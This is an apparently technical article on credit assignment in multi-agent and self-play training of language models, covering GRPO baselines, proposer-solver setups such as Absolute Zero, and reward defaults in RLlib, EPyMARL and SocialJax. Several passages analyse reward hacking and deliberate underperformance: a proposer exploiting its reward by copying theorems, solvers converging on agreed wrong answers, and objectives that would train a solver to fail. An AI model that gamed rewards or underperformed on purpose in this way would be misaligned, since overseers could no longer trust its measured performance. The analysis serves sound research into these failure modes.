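In the Stag Hunt, training with the same-episode baseline leads to hare from every starting point, not just those below two-thirds, because a hare hunter never does worse than its partner. In the taxi problem, the two returns are always equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The baseline is harmless in the zero-sum game, where the average return is zero in every episode, so testing only on zero-sum games would not reveal these problems.

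#### More copies

For n copies, the advantage is

```
A_i = R_i − (1/n) Σ_j R_j
    = ((n − 1)/n) · [ R_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j ]
```

The factor in front only changes the step size. Inside the brackets, each other copy's return has an effective weight of w = −1/(n − 1), as in the evolution strategies population whose members play one another. With 100 copies, each of these weights is about −0.01, but together they add up to −1.

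When the program subtracts the average return of all copies in the same episode, an action gets no credit for reward that every copy receives equally. In the public-goods game, the pot pays every copy the same amount, so the payout cancels and the advantage is the average contribution minus the copy's own. Contributing more always lowers a copy's advantage, whatever the pot pays. If the pot multiplied contributions by 1,000 instead of 3, own-return training would teach 100 copies to contribute everything, since each would get back 10 for every unit it put in, but training with the same-episode baseline would still teach them to contribute nothing.

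Some games build the same comparison into the reward. In the negotiation game of *Breaking the Impasse*, the player whose inventory is worth more at the end wins, and the game is a draw if the values are equal or the turns run out. A trade that benefits both players equally therefore earns them no more reward than failing to agree. Because this comparison comes from the game's reward rather than the baseline, changing the estimator would not remove it.

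### What belongs in a GRPO group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes this question practical, because it computes its baseline from a group of samples. It is a widely used method for training language models and has no critic. In the usual setting, the program samples several responses to one prompt and gives response i the advantage

```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
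```

Subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward doesn't change the objective, because the responses are independent attempts and one cannot affect another's reward. The mean includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the difference by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses.

In a game, the programmer has to decide what counts as a group. Several choices are possible when n copies play K episodes from the same starting position:

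| Group | Weight on each other copy in the episode |
|---|---|
| One seat across K episodes | 0 |
| All seats across K episodes | −1/(nK − 1) |
| All seats within one episode | −1/(n − 1) |

These weights describe the effect of subtracting the mean. With two copies and eight episodes, pooling the seats gives a weight of −1/15. In the Stag Hunt, the copies then learn to hunt stag only if their starting probability of doing so is above 0.71, up from 0.67. A single episode per group gives the full effect, and adding episodes makes it smaller.

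A pooled running average can leak in the same way, depending on when it is updated. If *SPIRAL*'s program kept one average for both seats and updated it after each seat's return, the second seat's baseline would include 5 percent of the first seat's return from the same game. Separate averages avoid this leak. In games with partly shared interests, that is a better reason to use them than the bias *Breaking the Impasse* describes.

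*Breaking the Impasse* tests a competing version of GRPO that forms separate groups for each role. Against three outside opponents, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won an average of 42.0, 19.2 and 27.9 percent of matches in the three test games, compared with 45.9, 16.8 and 27.7 percent for *SPIRAL*. Neither method was consistently better, as one might expect of two valid baselines for the same objective.

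### One output scored in both seats

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that sees the payoff table of a zero-sum game and writes a strategy for each player in a single response. If we scored response k twice, with r_k for the row player and −r_k for the column player, and put all 2G rewards into one group, the learning signal would disappear.

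They prove that the update from these rewards is then exactly zero. The rewards come in opposite pairs, so the group's mean is zero. If σ is the standard deviation, the two advantages of response k are r_k/σ and −r_k/σ. Both multiply the gradient of the same text's log-probability:

```
(r_k/σ) ∇log π(y_k) − (r_k/σ) ∇log π(y_k) = 0
```

This holds for every batch, not just on average. Many programs add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. That penalty would still have an effect, but it contains no information about how to play.

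The cancellation occurs because both seats use the same text. It would happen even without GRPO's normalization, since r_k and −r_k sum to zero. Separate groups for the two roles would not prevent it, because the column group would contain the row group's rewards with their signs reversed, and every response would still get two opposite advantages. In *SPIRAL*, the model writes separate text in each seat. The update makes the winner's text more probable and the loser's less probable, and the two gradients need not cancel because they are gradients of different log-probabilities.

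Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each response one reward, which rises as the two players' total regret falls. Both seats therefore share one objective, as in Li and Wellman's method. They trained the model on games with two or three actions per player. With four attempts at each game with five actions, it found a near-equilibrium at least once in 37 percent of games, up from 2 percent. Results across three runs ranged from 14 to 58 percent. A model trained on correct solutions reached 61 percent.

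### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's other step, dividing by the standard deviation, can change how much each seat contributes to the update. If all seats share one standard deviation, every advantage is scaled by the same factor and the seats keep their relative weights. If each seat has its own standard deviation, a seat whose returns vary less gains weight relative to the others.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two seats' returns always have the same standard deviation, because one is the negative of the other. Dividing by that standard deviation can still change the balance between different games. When one seat wins 99 percent of the time, each seat's standard deviation is about 0.2, so the division makes the updates from that game about five times larger.

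The seats' relative weights do change in the game from the RLlib forum, where cooperation gains agent A 15 and costs B 5. Suppose again that the network cannot tell the seats apart, so both push on one probability of cooperating, c. Let s be a standard deviation common to both seats, and let d be the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 when both cooperate and 0 otherwise. A's returns then have a standard deviation of 15d and B's of 5d:

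| Divisor | Push from seat A | Push from seat B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +15c | −5c | +10c |
| One for both seats | +15c/s | −5c/s | +10c/s |
| A separate one for each seat | +c/d | −c/d | 0 |

With no divisor or a common one, the policy learns to cooperate. With separate divisors, B's loss of 5 counts as much as A's gain of 15, so their contributions to the gradient cancel on average. If the network can tell the seats apart, B still learns to refuse, whichever of these divisors is used.

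Separate divisors can be useful when seats' rewards are on different scales. If one seat's rewards are in dollars and another's in cents, a common divisor lets the seat with the larger numbers dominate the updates to the shared weights. But the programmer has to decide how the seats' interests compare, and dividing by each seat's standard deviation bases that comparison on how much the returns happened to vary in the latest batch.

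Some programs do not divide by the standard deviation. *SPIRAL* only subtracts its running averages. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) trains one vision-language model in three roles: introducing an error into an image caption, judging whether the caption matches the image, and repairing the caption. It subtracts the group's mean reward but skips the division to preserve the scale of the rewards and avoid unstable updates when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

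## When one model sets tasks for itself, whose reward trains which role?

In proposer-solver self-play, a proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it, and a program checks the answer. The proposer earns more for problems the solver often gets wrong, so the two roles have opposite interests in how often the solver succeeds.

The method descends from asymmetric self-play, in which one agent sets tasks for another. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play in 2018. Researchers now use the method with language models because it supplies practice problems without people having to write them. Usually one model plays both roles, and the prompt specifies which one it is playing.

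### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a model on problems about short Python programs. Each problem concerns a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply a missing part. It predicts the output, finds an input that gives a stated output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples. Training repeats these steps:

1. The proposer sees earlier material from a growing store of problems and writes a new problem.
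2. Python runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs in two runs.
3. The solver attempts the problem eight times, which gives an estimate of its solve rate, s.
4. The solver answers a batch of problems, and Python checks the answers.
5. One update changes the shared weights, using the rewards from both roles.

The rewards are

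```
proposer:  r_P = 1 − s    if 0 < s < 1
           r_P = 0        if s = 0 or s = 1

solver:    r_S = 1        if the answer is correct
           r_S = 0        otherwise
```

The proposer gets nothing at either extreme because the solver has little to learn from a problem it always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues combine the two rewards in one objective, which the weights θ should maximize:

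```
J(θ) = E[ r_P(problem, θ) + λ r_S(answer) ]
```

Here λ, which is unrelated to the λ in GAE, sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. The proposer's reward depends on θ in two ways, because the same weights generate the problem and determine how often the solver gets it right.

### One sum cannot push the solve rate both ways

Suppose the solver makes so many attempts that the estimate of s is exact, and s lies strictly between 0 and 1. The solver's expected reward is s, so for a given problem the objective is

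```
(1 − s) + λs  =  1 − (1 − λ)s
```

With λ = 1, this equals 1 whatever the solve rate s. A program that followed the full derivative would then train neither the proposer to write harder problems nor the solver to answer them correctly. With λ below 1, the objective rises as s falls, so the solver would learn to fail. With λ above 1, the solver would learn to succeed, but the proposer would learn to write easier problems.

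No value of λ makes the proposer and solver compete as intended, because both roles affect the objective only through s. A single function of s cannot reward the proposer for lowering s and the solver for raising it.

The remedy is own-return training, which credits each role only with its own reward. To compare the two updates, choose units in which one unit of extra difficulty lowers s by 1 and one unit of extra skill raises it by 1, for small changes:

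| λ | Full derivative: difficulty | Full derivative: skill | Role-wise: difficulty | Role-wise: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

With role-wise credit, difficulty and skill both rise for every positive λ because the update leaves out two cross effects: the solver's effect on the proposer's reward and the proposer's effect on the solver's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, leaving out the cross effect led the copies to a worse outcome for both.

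Zhao and colleagues' program uses role-wise credit, although the written objective does not call for it. The program computes the advantage of each response as

```
A = (r − μ_task,role) / σ_task,role
```

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that type of problem and that role. Three types and two roles give six separate baselines, which reduce noise in the same way as role-conditioned advantages in games. The program then multiplies the gradient of the proposer's text by the proposer's advantage and the gradient of the solver's text by the solver's. The eight attempts in step 3 only estimate s. To follow the full derivative, the program would also have to multiply the gradients of those attempts by the proposer's reward, and the gradient of the proposal by the solver's.

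Dividing by σ also makes λ irrelevant, because doubling all the solver's rewards would double their standard deviation and leave every advantage unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list no value for λ among their training settings, and adding one to this program would have no effect.

Implementing the written objective literally could produce very different behavior. For example, an evolution-strategies program that scored each noisy version of the model by the sum of both roles' rewards would follow the full derivative. With λ below 1, it could teach the solver to fail.

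### How hard a problem pays best

With only eight attempts, the proposer's best solve rate is not just above zero, because a very hard problem will often go unsolved in all eight and earn nothing. If the solver makes n independent attempts, it fails all of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Without the special case for unsolved problems, the proposer's expected reward would be 1 − s. The special case removes a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails. (When every attempt succeeds, 1 − s is zero anyway.) The expected reward and its slope are therefore

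```
expected reward:  1 − s − (1 − s)ⁿ
slope in s:       −1 + n(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹
```

For n = 8, this gives:

| True solve rate s | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proposer reward | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Slope in s | +2.83 | about 0 | −0.94 | −1.00 |

The proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and it falls as problems get easier or harder than that.

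The special case also changes the sum of the two rewards. With λ = 1, the expected sum is 1 − (1 − s)⁸, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Following the sum's full derivative would still train the solver to succeed, but only weakly once s is moderately high. At s = 0.5, the slope is about +0.06, compared with +1 under role-wise credit. With λ = 0.5, following the full derivative would train the solver to fail whenever it solved more than about a third of the problems.

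#### The penalty for wrong answers

In practice, the solver gets −0.5 rather than 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a formatting error. If every answer is in the correct format, the solver's expected reward becomes

```
s − 0.5(1 − s)  =  1.5s − 0.5
```

Its slope is 1.5 instead of 1, so the penalty has the same effect on the written objective as raising λ by half. With many attempts and λ = 1, the slopes now add up to +0.5 instead of cancelling. The full derivative would then train the solver to succeed and the proposer to set easier problems. It would train the solver to fail only if λ were below 2/3.

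The normalization in the actual program also cancels this effect, so rewards of 1 and −0.5 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The penalty still matters when some answers contain formatting errors, because it makes a wrong answer score higher than an unreadable one.

A penalty on the proposer would change which task difficulty earns it the most reward. *CompassPlay* (2026), a later paper that builds on Absolute Zero, reports that the code it starts from gives proposals a fixed penalty instead of zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With a penalty of 0.5, the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's expected reward would rise from about 0.26 to 0.30.

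### How much the proposer's reward contributes

Zhao and colleagues started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 40.2 to 50.4 percent on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in their comparison, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems collected by people. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

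In an ablation by Zhao and colleagues, training only the solver produced about four-fifths of the gain from training both roles. They kept asking a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model for problems but updated it only on its answers. It reached 45.4 percent, compared with 46.8 percent when they trained both roles and 39.8 percent before training. They suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other during training.

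*CompassPlay* repeats this comparison with the 7-billion-parameter coding model. On three coding tests, average accuracy rose from 46.6 percent to 55.0 with solver training alone, and to 56.9 when the proposer was also trained with Absolute Zero's reward. On five mathematics tests, solver training alone scored 48.0 percent and training both roles scored 47.7, so training the proposer brought no measurable benefit there. The solver-only figures come from one run and the others from three.

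Even an untrained proposer changes in these comparisons, because it shares its weights with the solver and the solver's rewards update them. A frozen second model would be a stricter control.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied what the proposer learns. They ran Absolute Zero on coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then collected 800 output-prediction questions from different stages of training. The original and trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model each answered every question eight times. Questions from later stages were harder. The same two versions answered questions from every stage, so the trend reflects a change in the questions and not a solver that had learned to fail.

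They also tried a proposer reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

```
r_P = 1 − 2|s − 0.5|     if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise
```

Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. This reward would create a new conflict under the written objective. Above s = 0.5, the reward falls by 2 for each unit of s, so with λ = 1 and many attempts, the full derivative would train the solver to get no more than half the answers right. With role-wise credit, the solver would still be trained to improve.

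Chae and colleagues measured the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than the originals when k was small and worse when k was large, although the difference at large k was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mostly makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already find.

### When self-play collapses

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) produced failures under controlled conditions in which the solver stopped solving problems. Their results point to causes other than the solver giving up its own reward to raise the proposer's, although that would look the same.

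They trained one 4-billion-parameter model in both roles, with a separate objective for each. The solver had to predict a Python program's output. They varied three parts of the system:

- **The gate** decides which problems enter the training data. When it is on, a program must run without errors and give the same output twice. When it is off, any proposal in a readable format gets in.
- **The solver's reward** depends either on the true output or on agreement, meaning the share of its 16 answers to a problem that match the answer being scored.
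- **The proposer's reward** is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, judged either by the true output or by the output the proposer claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one integer as its value. The table gives accuracy after training:

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
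|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

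With the gate on, the model learned under every combination of rewards they tried. Without it, every Python run collapsed.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Its own reward is enough to explain this, because agreement earns the maximum reward of 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. A proposer judged by the true output also gets 1, because the solver's accuracy is 0. The rewards might look the same if the solver had learned to fail in order to raise the proposer's reward.

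Solvers judged by the true output failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details like random ordering or how decimals were displayed, and the reward stopped being informative. In the artificial language, where such programs cannot exist, these solvers stayed close to their original accuracy. The proposer was still rewarded for their failures there, so if that reward had trained the solver, accuracy should have dropped in that language too.

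Pu and colleagues also report that, without the gate, a solver trained on agreement collapsed faster in Python when the proposer was judged by the true output. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner problems, on which the solver's answers converge more easily. In the artificial language, however, the model with that proposer had the higher final score, 0.38 compared with 0.18 for the model with the other proposer.

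Accuracy collapsed even when the gate still rejected most faulty programs. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the proposer was judged by its claimed output, Python accuracy was 0.674 if the gate rejected every faulty program, 0.651 if it let 20 percent through, and 0.004 if it let 40 percent through. Even at 5 percent, the solver's reward began to diverge from its accuracy during training. A rising reward can therefore hide the problem until accuracy on new test questions falls.

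Late in training, the strict gate let fewer than 1 percent of proposals into the training data, and learning stalled. The proposer's reward may have contributed, because it makes no exception for unsolvable problems and is therefore highest when the solver never succeeds.

### Rewarding what a problem teaches

Two problems with the same solve rate can differ greatly in what the solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* therefore replaces 1 − s with an estimate of how much a problem would help the solver on a chosen set of reference problems. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new problem, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem changes the weights by −ηg, which lowers the reference loss L_ref by approximately

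```
L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)  ≈  η ⟨g, g_ref⟩
```

The brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. A large gradient could raise the inner product without pointing in a better direction, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and g_ref. As in Absolute Zero, only problems the solver gets right some of the time qualify.

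The coding experiments used 32 mathematics problems as the reference and otherwise kept Absolute Zero's training procedure. Across three runs, the new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9 to 58.4 percent on coding and from 47.7 to 50.4 percent on mathematics. Training took 95 GPU-hours (hours of one graphics processor's time), compared with 71 for Absolute Zero. When both methods used 69 GPU-hours, the advantage shrank to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The new method also had information that Absolute Zero lacked, because people supplied the reference solutions.

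In a second set of experiments, the models proved theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. The reference gradient came from the original theorem's proof, so the proposer could most easily get a high reward by repeating that theorem. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were close copies, many with only the names changed. With the reward 1 − s, the share of close copies was below 1 percent by iteration 40.

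When the cosine was multiplied by a measure of how much the new statement differs from the old one, copying stayed below 0.5 percent from iteration 60 on. With this correction, the solver proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with 1 − s, using 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150 the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 with the correction and 2,010 with 1 − s. Each figure comes from a single run.

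In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove most of the direct conflict between the roles. Their model writes and solves optimization problems, such as how to schedule work at the lowest cost. The proposer is rewarded for problems that are valid, come with correct code and have a suitably complex structure. This reward does not depend on whether the solver succeeds on the problem, so even an objective that summed both roles' rewards would give the solver no immediate reason to fail. The solver still influences later rewards, because the program updates its complexity target using problems of medium difficulty for the solver. Jiang and colleagues report better results with this proposer reward than with one based on the solve rate.

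### Do solvers fail to help the proposer, and would separate weights matter?

No solver in the experiments above was reported to underperform in order to raise the proposer's reward, but none of the experiments was designed to test for this. Role-wise credit gives the solver no direct incentive to underperform for that purpose.

The conflict comes from crediting the solver's answers with the proposer's reward, so using separate networks would not fix the objective as written. If the proposer and solver were two networks and both followed the full derivative of the sum, their slopes would be the same as in the earlier table, and with λ below 1 the solver would still learn to fail.

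Even with role-wise credit, training one role can affect the other because they share weights. Separate weights would prevent this. Suppose that raising one shared weight by a unit makes the proposer's problems harder by 2 units but lowers the solver's skill by 1. With λ = 1 and the units used earlier, the proposer's reward pushes this weight up at a rate of 2 and the solver's reward pushes it down at a rate of 1. The weight therefore rises and the solver gets worse, although no term in the update rewards the solver for failing. In a real model, the role prompt indicates which agent is acting, so other weights may compensate.

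Sharing can also help. Jiang and colleagues argue that learning to write valid problems makes the model better at solving them, and vice versa. The solver-only ablations measure the combined effect of this transfer, any interference between the roles, and better practice problems. Interference may exist, but it did not outweigh the benefits by much in any of these tests.

*CompassPlay* used shared weights for coding and separate models for theorem proving, but the tasks and reference problems also differed, so its results can't isolate the effect of sharing. The copying occurred in the experiments with separate models, which shows that a proposer with its own weights can still exploit a badly chosen reward. A direct test would train both roles on the same tasks with the same rewards, once with one network and once with two, and compare the solvers on problems that neither proposer wrote.

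## How do software libraries and benchmarks settle whose reward an agent receives?

An estimator works with whatever numbers reach it as rewards. In a multi-agent library, several pieces of code handle a reward between the environment and the weight update, and any of them can replace an agent's own reward with the group's. Suppose the update code is a correct own-return estimator, but an earlier step has given every copy the sum S of all the copies' returns. The update is then

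```
Σ_i S g_i  =  S Σ_i g_i
```

which is the summed-return estimator. Someone who reads only the update code won't notice.

### From the environment to the update

The environment first determines which agent receives each reward. In RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the Ray project, each step returns a dictionary with a separate reward for each agent. Ray's current guide, *Multi-agent environments*, explains that one agent's action can trigger a reward for another agent that isn't acting. In its tic-tac-toe example, the winning move gives +1 to the player who made it and −1 to the waiting opponent.

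The code in the same example gives a player −0.5 for choosing an occupied square and gives the opponent nothing, although the guide's text lists the penalty as −5 and a comment in the code lists it as −1. If a later step added the two players' rewards, wins and losses would cancel and only the penalty would remain. A shared policy trained on that sum would learn to make legal moves but not to win, while its reward curve rose as if training were going well.

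Wrappers, which sit between the environment and the learner, can add agents' rewards together. RLlib can group several agents into one, whose action is the list of all their actions. According to Ray's *MultiAgentEnv API*, the group's reward is the sum of its members' rewards, and RLlib keeps the individual rewards only as extra information. Some algorithms need groups, but a user in the forum thread *Achieving individual rewards with agent grouping* grouped agents so that they could exchange messages within a step. The user then found that RLlib had replaced their individual rewards with one total.

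The next choice is which network controls which agent. If an RLlib user doesn't specify this, Ray's source code (in a copy from 2024) assigns every agent to a single "default_policy". The agents therefore share weights by default, but each agent's reward stays in its own trajectory.

Then the program computes advantages. In RLlib's older interface, described in Ray's *RLlib Package Reference*, the code for this step handles one agent's trajectory at a time and receives the other agents' data as a separate, optional input. The ordinary calculation ignores that input, so PPO with a shared policy is own-return training, which answers the question posed in *Multi agent policy optimization in competitive settings*. A programmer could write a custom version that adds the other agents' rewards.

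TorchRL, the reinforcement learning library for PyTorch, uses the shape of the reward data to determine whose reward each agent receives. PyTorch's *MultiAgentGAE* describes code that takes one predicted value per agent. If the rewards also have an entry per agent, the code uses them as they are. If the environment supplies one number for the whole team, the code copies it to every agent before computing advantages. Each agent's actions then get credit for the team's result, even though the user hasn't changed a reward setting.

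For language models, a loss mask also marks which words in a transcript the update should train the model on.

RLlib's main reward curve shows the sum of the agents' rewards. A programmer who tries 50 settings and keeps the run with the highest curve therefore selects for a high total, even if every update used individual rewards.

### What the defaults are

EPyMARL, a widely used collection of multi-agent algorithms, has the default most likely to surprise a user. It extends PyMARL. *MARLlib* (2022) explains that PyMARL's algorithms were all for SMAC, a set of StarCraft battles in which the agents share a team reward. PyMARL also assumed that agents share parameters, according to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), which introduced EPyMARL.

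EPyMARL could train only on common rewards until June 2024, according to its *Extended Python MARL framework*. In environments that reward agents individually, such as a foraging game and a robot warehouse, it added up the rewards and gave every agent the total. Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0* announced support for individual rewards but kept common rewards as the default so that new results would be comparable with earlier ones. A user has to set `common_reward=False` to give each agent its own reward.

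This affects how to read papers that used the older version. "Independent" in "independent PPO" means that each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations. It doesn't mean that each agent trains on its own return. With EPyMARL's default, independent PPO trains a shared policy on the sum of the agents' returns. A user can replace the sum with the mean, which divides every reward by the number of agents and leaves the direction of the expected gradient the same.

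Six of its algorithms, including independent PPO and MAPPO, work with individual rewards. Others, such as QMIX and VDN, need a single team reward because they combine the agents' value estimates into one estimate for the team.

#### A task that mixes both kinds of reward

The particle environments are simple simulations of moving dots. In one of them, simple_spread, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. Farama's *Simple Spread*, in the edition for PettingZoo 1.22.3, defines a global reward, which falls with the distance from each landmark to the closest agent, and a local penalty of 1 for each collision. A setting called `local_ratio` mixes them:

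```
reward = local_ratio × local + (1 − local_ratio) × global
```

Farama's *Simple Spread* lists a default of 0.5 for version 3 of the task. At this setting, all agents share an interest in covering landmarks, and each also has a private interest in avoiding its own collisions.

Adding up the agents' rewards would change the balance between reducing distance and avoiding collisions. For a single agent, a collision lowers the reward as much as one unit of distance. The total for three agents counts the distance three times but a collision only twice, once for each agent that collided, so a collision counts two-thirds as much as a unit of distance. A policy trained on the summed return should therefore tolerate more collisions. Two papers can both report results on "simple_spread" and have trained for different objectives. OpenRL's copy of the task, for instance, sets a flag named `collaborative`,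 which in the original particle environments gave every agent the sum of all rewards.

#### Defaults compared

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine games in which individual and group interests conflict. Most are much faster adaptations of games from Melting Pot 2.0, a multi-agent test suite. *SocialJax* describes JaxMARL, an earlier fast library, as geared mainly toward cooperative tasks, with two social dilemmas among its environments.

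| Software | Who gets the reward by default | Where the choice sits | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLlib (current guide) | Each agent gets its own | Environment's reward dictionary | Group the agents, which sums their rewards |
| EPyMARL 2.0 (June 2024) | Every agent gets the sum | `common_reward=True` | Set it to False, for six algorithms |
| TorchRL (current documentation) | Depends on the environment | Shape of the reward data | Change what the environment returns |
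| JaxMARL (2023) | Depends on the environment, usually cooperative | Environment | Add a wrapper |
| PettingZoo, simple_spread v3 | Half common, half each agent's own | `local_ratio=0.5` | Set any value from 0 to 1 |
| SMAC (2019) | The team gets one reward | Environment | Rewrite the reward function |
| Overcooked (2019) | Both cooks get the reward for each soup | Environment | Rewrite the reward function |
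| Melting Pot 2.0 (2022) | Each player gets its own | Environment | Add a wrapper |
| SocialJax, independent PPO in Clean Up (2025) | Each agent gets its own | `shared_rewards=False` | Set it to True |
| SocialJax, MAPPO in Clean Up (2025) | Every agent gets a common reward | `shared_rewards=True` | Set it to False |

The last two rows can mislead anyone who compares the algorithms under their supplied settings. Guo and colleagues write that MAPPO's centralized critic encourages prosocial behavior, but their MAPPO settings also give all agents a common reward. A centralized critic need not change the objective, so the common reward more likely explains the cooperation. When MAPPO and independent PPO were both trained on common rewards, which is a fair test of the critic, MAPPO did better in some games but worse in others, and its training was less stable.

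### The same agents on individual and common rewards

SocialJax also provides the most direct measurement of how much the choice of reward matters. Guo and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO on individual rewards, on common rewards and on three mixtures. In the mixtures, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Its training reward is therefore

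```
U_i = s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j
```

Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives the effective weight w on every other agent's reward. Solving for s gives s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)w). In a game with seven agents and w = 0.5, an agent keeps a quarter of its own reward.

Average returns, in the original rewards of each game, were:

| Game | w = 0 (individual) | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 (common) |
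|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
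| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Guo and colleagues found that common rewards beat individual rewards in all nine games. Their main training curves come from shared networks. In a separate comparison, convergence was essentially the same whether agents shared one network or each had their own, so the choice of reward mattered far more than sharing weights.

In Coins, two players collect coins, and each player is assigned one of two colors. A player gets 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Agents trained on individual rewards collected about 101 coins of their own color. Their total return of 39 implies that they also took about 62 coins of the other player's color, since each of those lowers the total by 1. Agents trained on common rewards collected about 164 coins, nearly all of their own color. The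 two groups collected about the same number of coins but differed in which colors they took.

The payoffs can also be used to estimate how large w has to be. For an agent that gives the other player's reward a weight of w, taking that player's coin is worth 1 − 2w, or 1 − 3w if the other player would otherwise have collected it. The value therefore turns negative somewhere between w = 1/3 and w = 1/2. This is consistent with the results, in which cooperation was only partial at w = 0.25 and almost complete at w = 0.5.

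In Clean Up, seven agents collect apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so agents trained on individual rewards stopped cleaning enough for apples to grow, and earned 0. Agents earned the highest total with w = 0.5, more than when they were trained directly on the total. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for each agent to tell which of its actions helped and lets some agents benefit without contributing. This matches the extra noise in summed-return gradients described earlier. The result at w = 0.5 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 340, but its lead over the common reward is also large.

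Guo and colleagues also mixed policies trained on common rewards, which they called cooperators, with policies trained on individual rewards, which they called defectors, in the same game. They report that in six of the nine games, an agent whose partners all cooperated earned more as a cooperator than as a defector. Individual training still led to the poorer outcome, much as agents trained on their own returns in the Stag Hunt often end up hunting hare. The test compares only two policies, so another policy might still earn more by exploiting cooperators.

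A setting's name is not always a safe guide. SocialJax includes a method called social value orientation, with a setting of 0 degrees labeled "individualistic". It subtracts a penalty that depends on the angle

```
θ = arctan( average reward of the others / own reward )
```

At the 0-degree setting, the penalty grows when the others earn more relative to the agent. This gives the agent a reason to keep their rewards down, which an ordinary individual reward does not. The group's returns at this setting were 12 in Coins and 6 in Mushrooms, compared with 39 and 232 on individual rewards. In the three Harvest games, they were slightly higher than on individual rewards.

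### When a program stores a conversation as one sequence

A language-model trainer usually works with a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a reward and a loss mask, a design that suits one model answering one prompt. The mask has a 1 for each token the model should be trained on and a 0 for the rest, such as those in the user's questions. OpenDILab's LightRFT, for example, has separate functions for computing rewards, averaging over the tokens marked 1 and normalizing advantages across a batch.

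If two copies of a model talk to each other, the simplest way to reuse such a trainer is to join everything they wrote into one sequence. The model wrote all of it, so a mask for "text the model wrote" covers both copies' tokens. The logarithm of the sequence's probability is a sum over tokens, and its gradient is

```
∇log π(transcript) = g_1 + g_2
```

Multiplying this by one reward gives both copies' tokens credit for that reward. The program then computes a one-return joint estimator if the reward is copy 1's, or a summed-return estimator if it is the sum of both rewards. The programmer may have meant only to choose a convenient storage format.

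In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.5, the combinations of mask and reward give these average updates:

| Tokens in the mask | Reward | Average update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1's only | Copy 1's | −1.5 | Defection |
| Copy 2's only | Copy 1's | +3.5 | Cooperation |
| Both copies' | Copy 1's | +2 | Cooperation |
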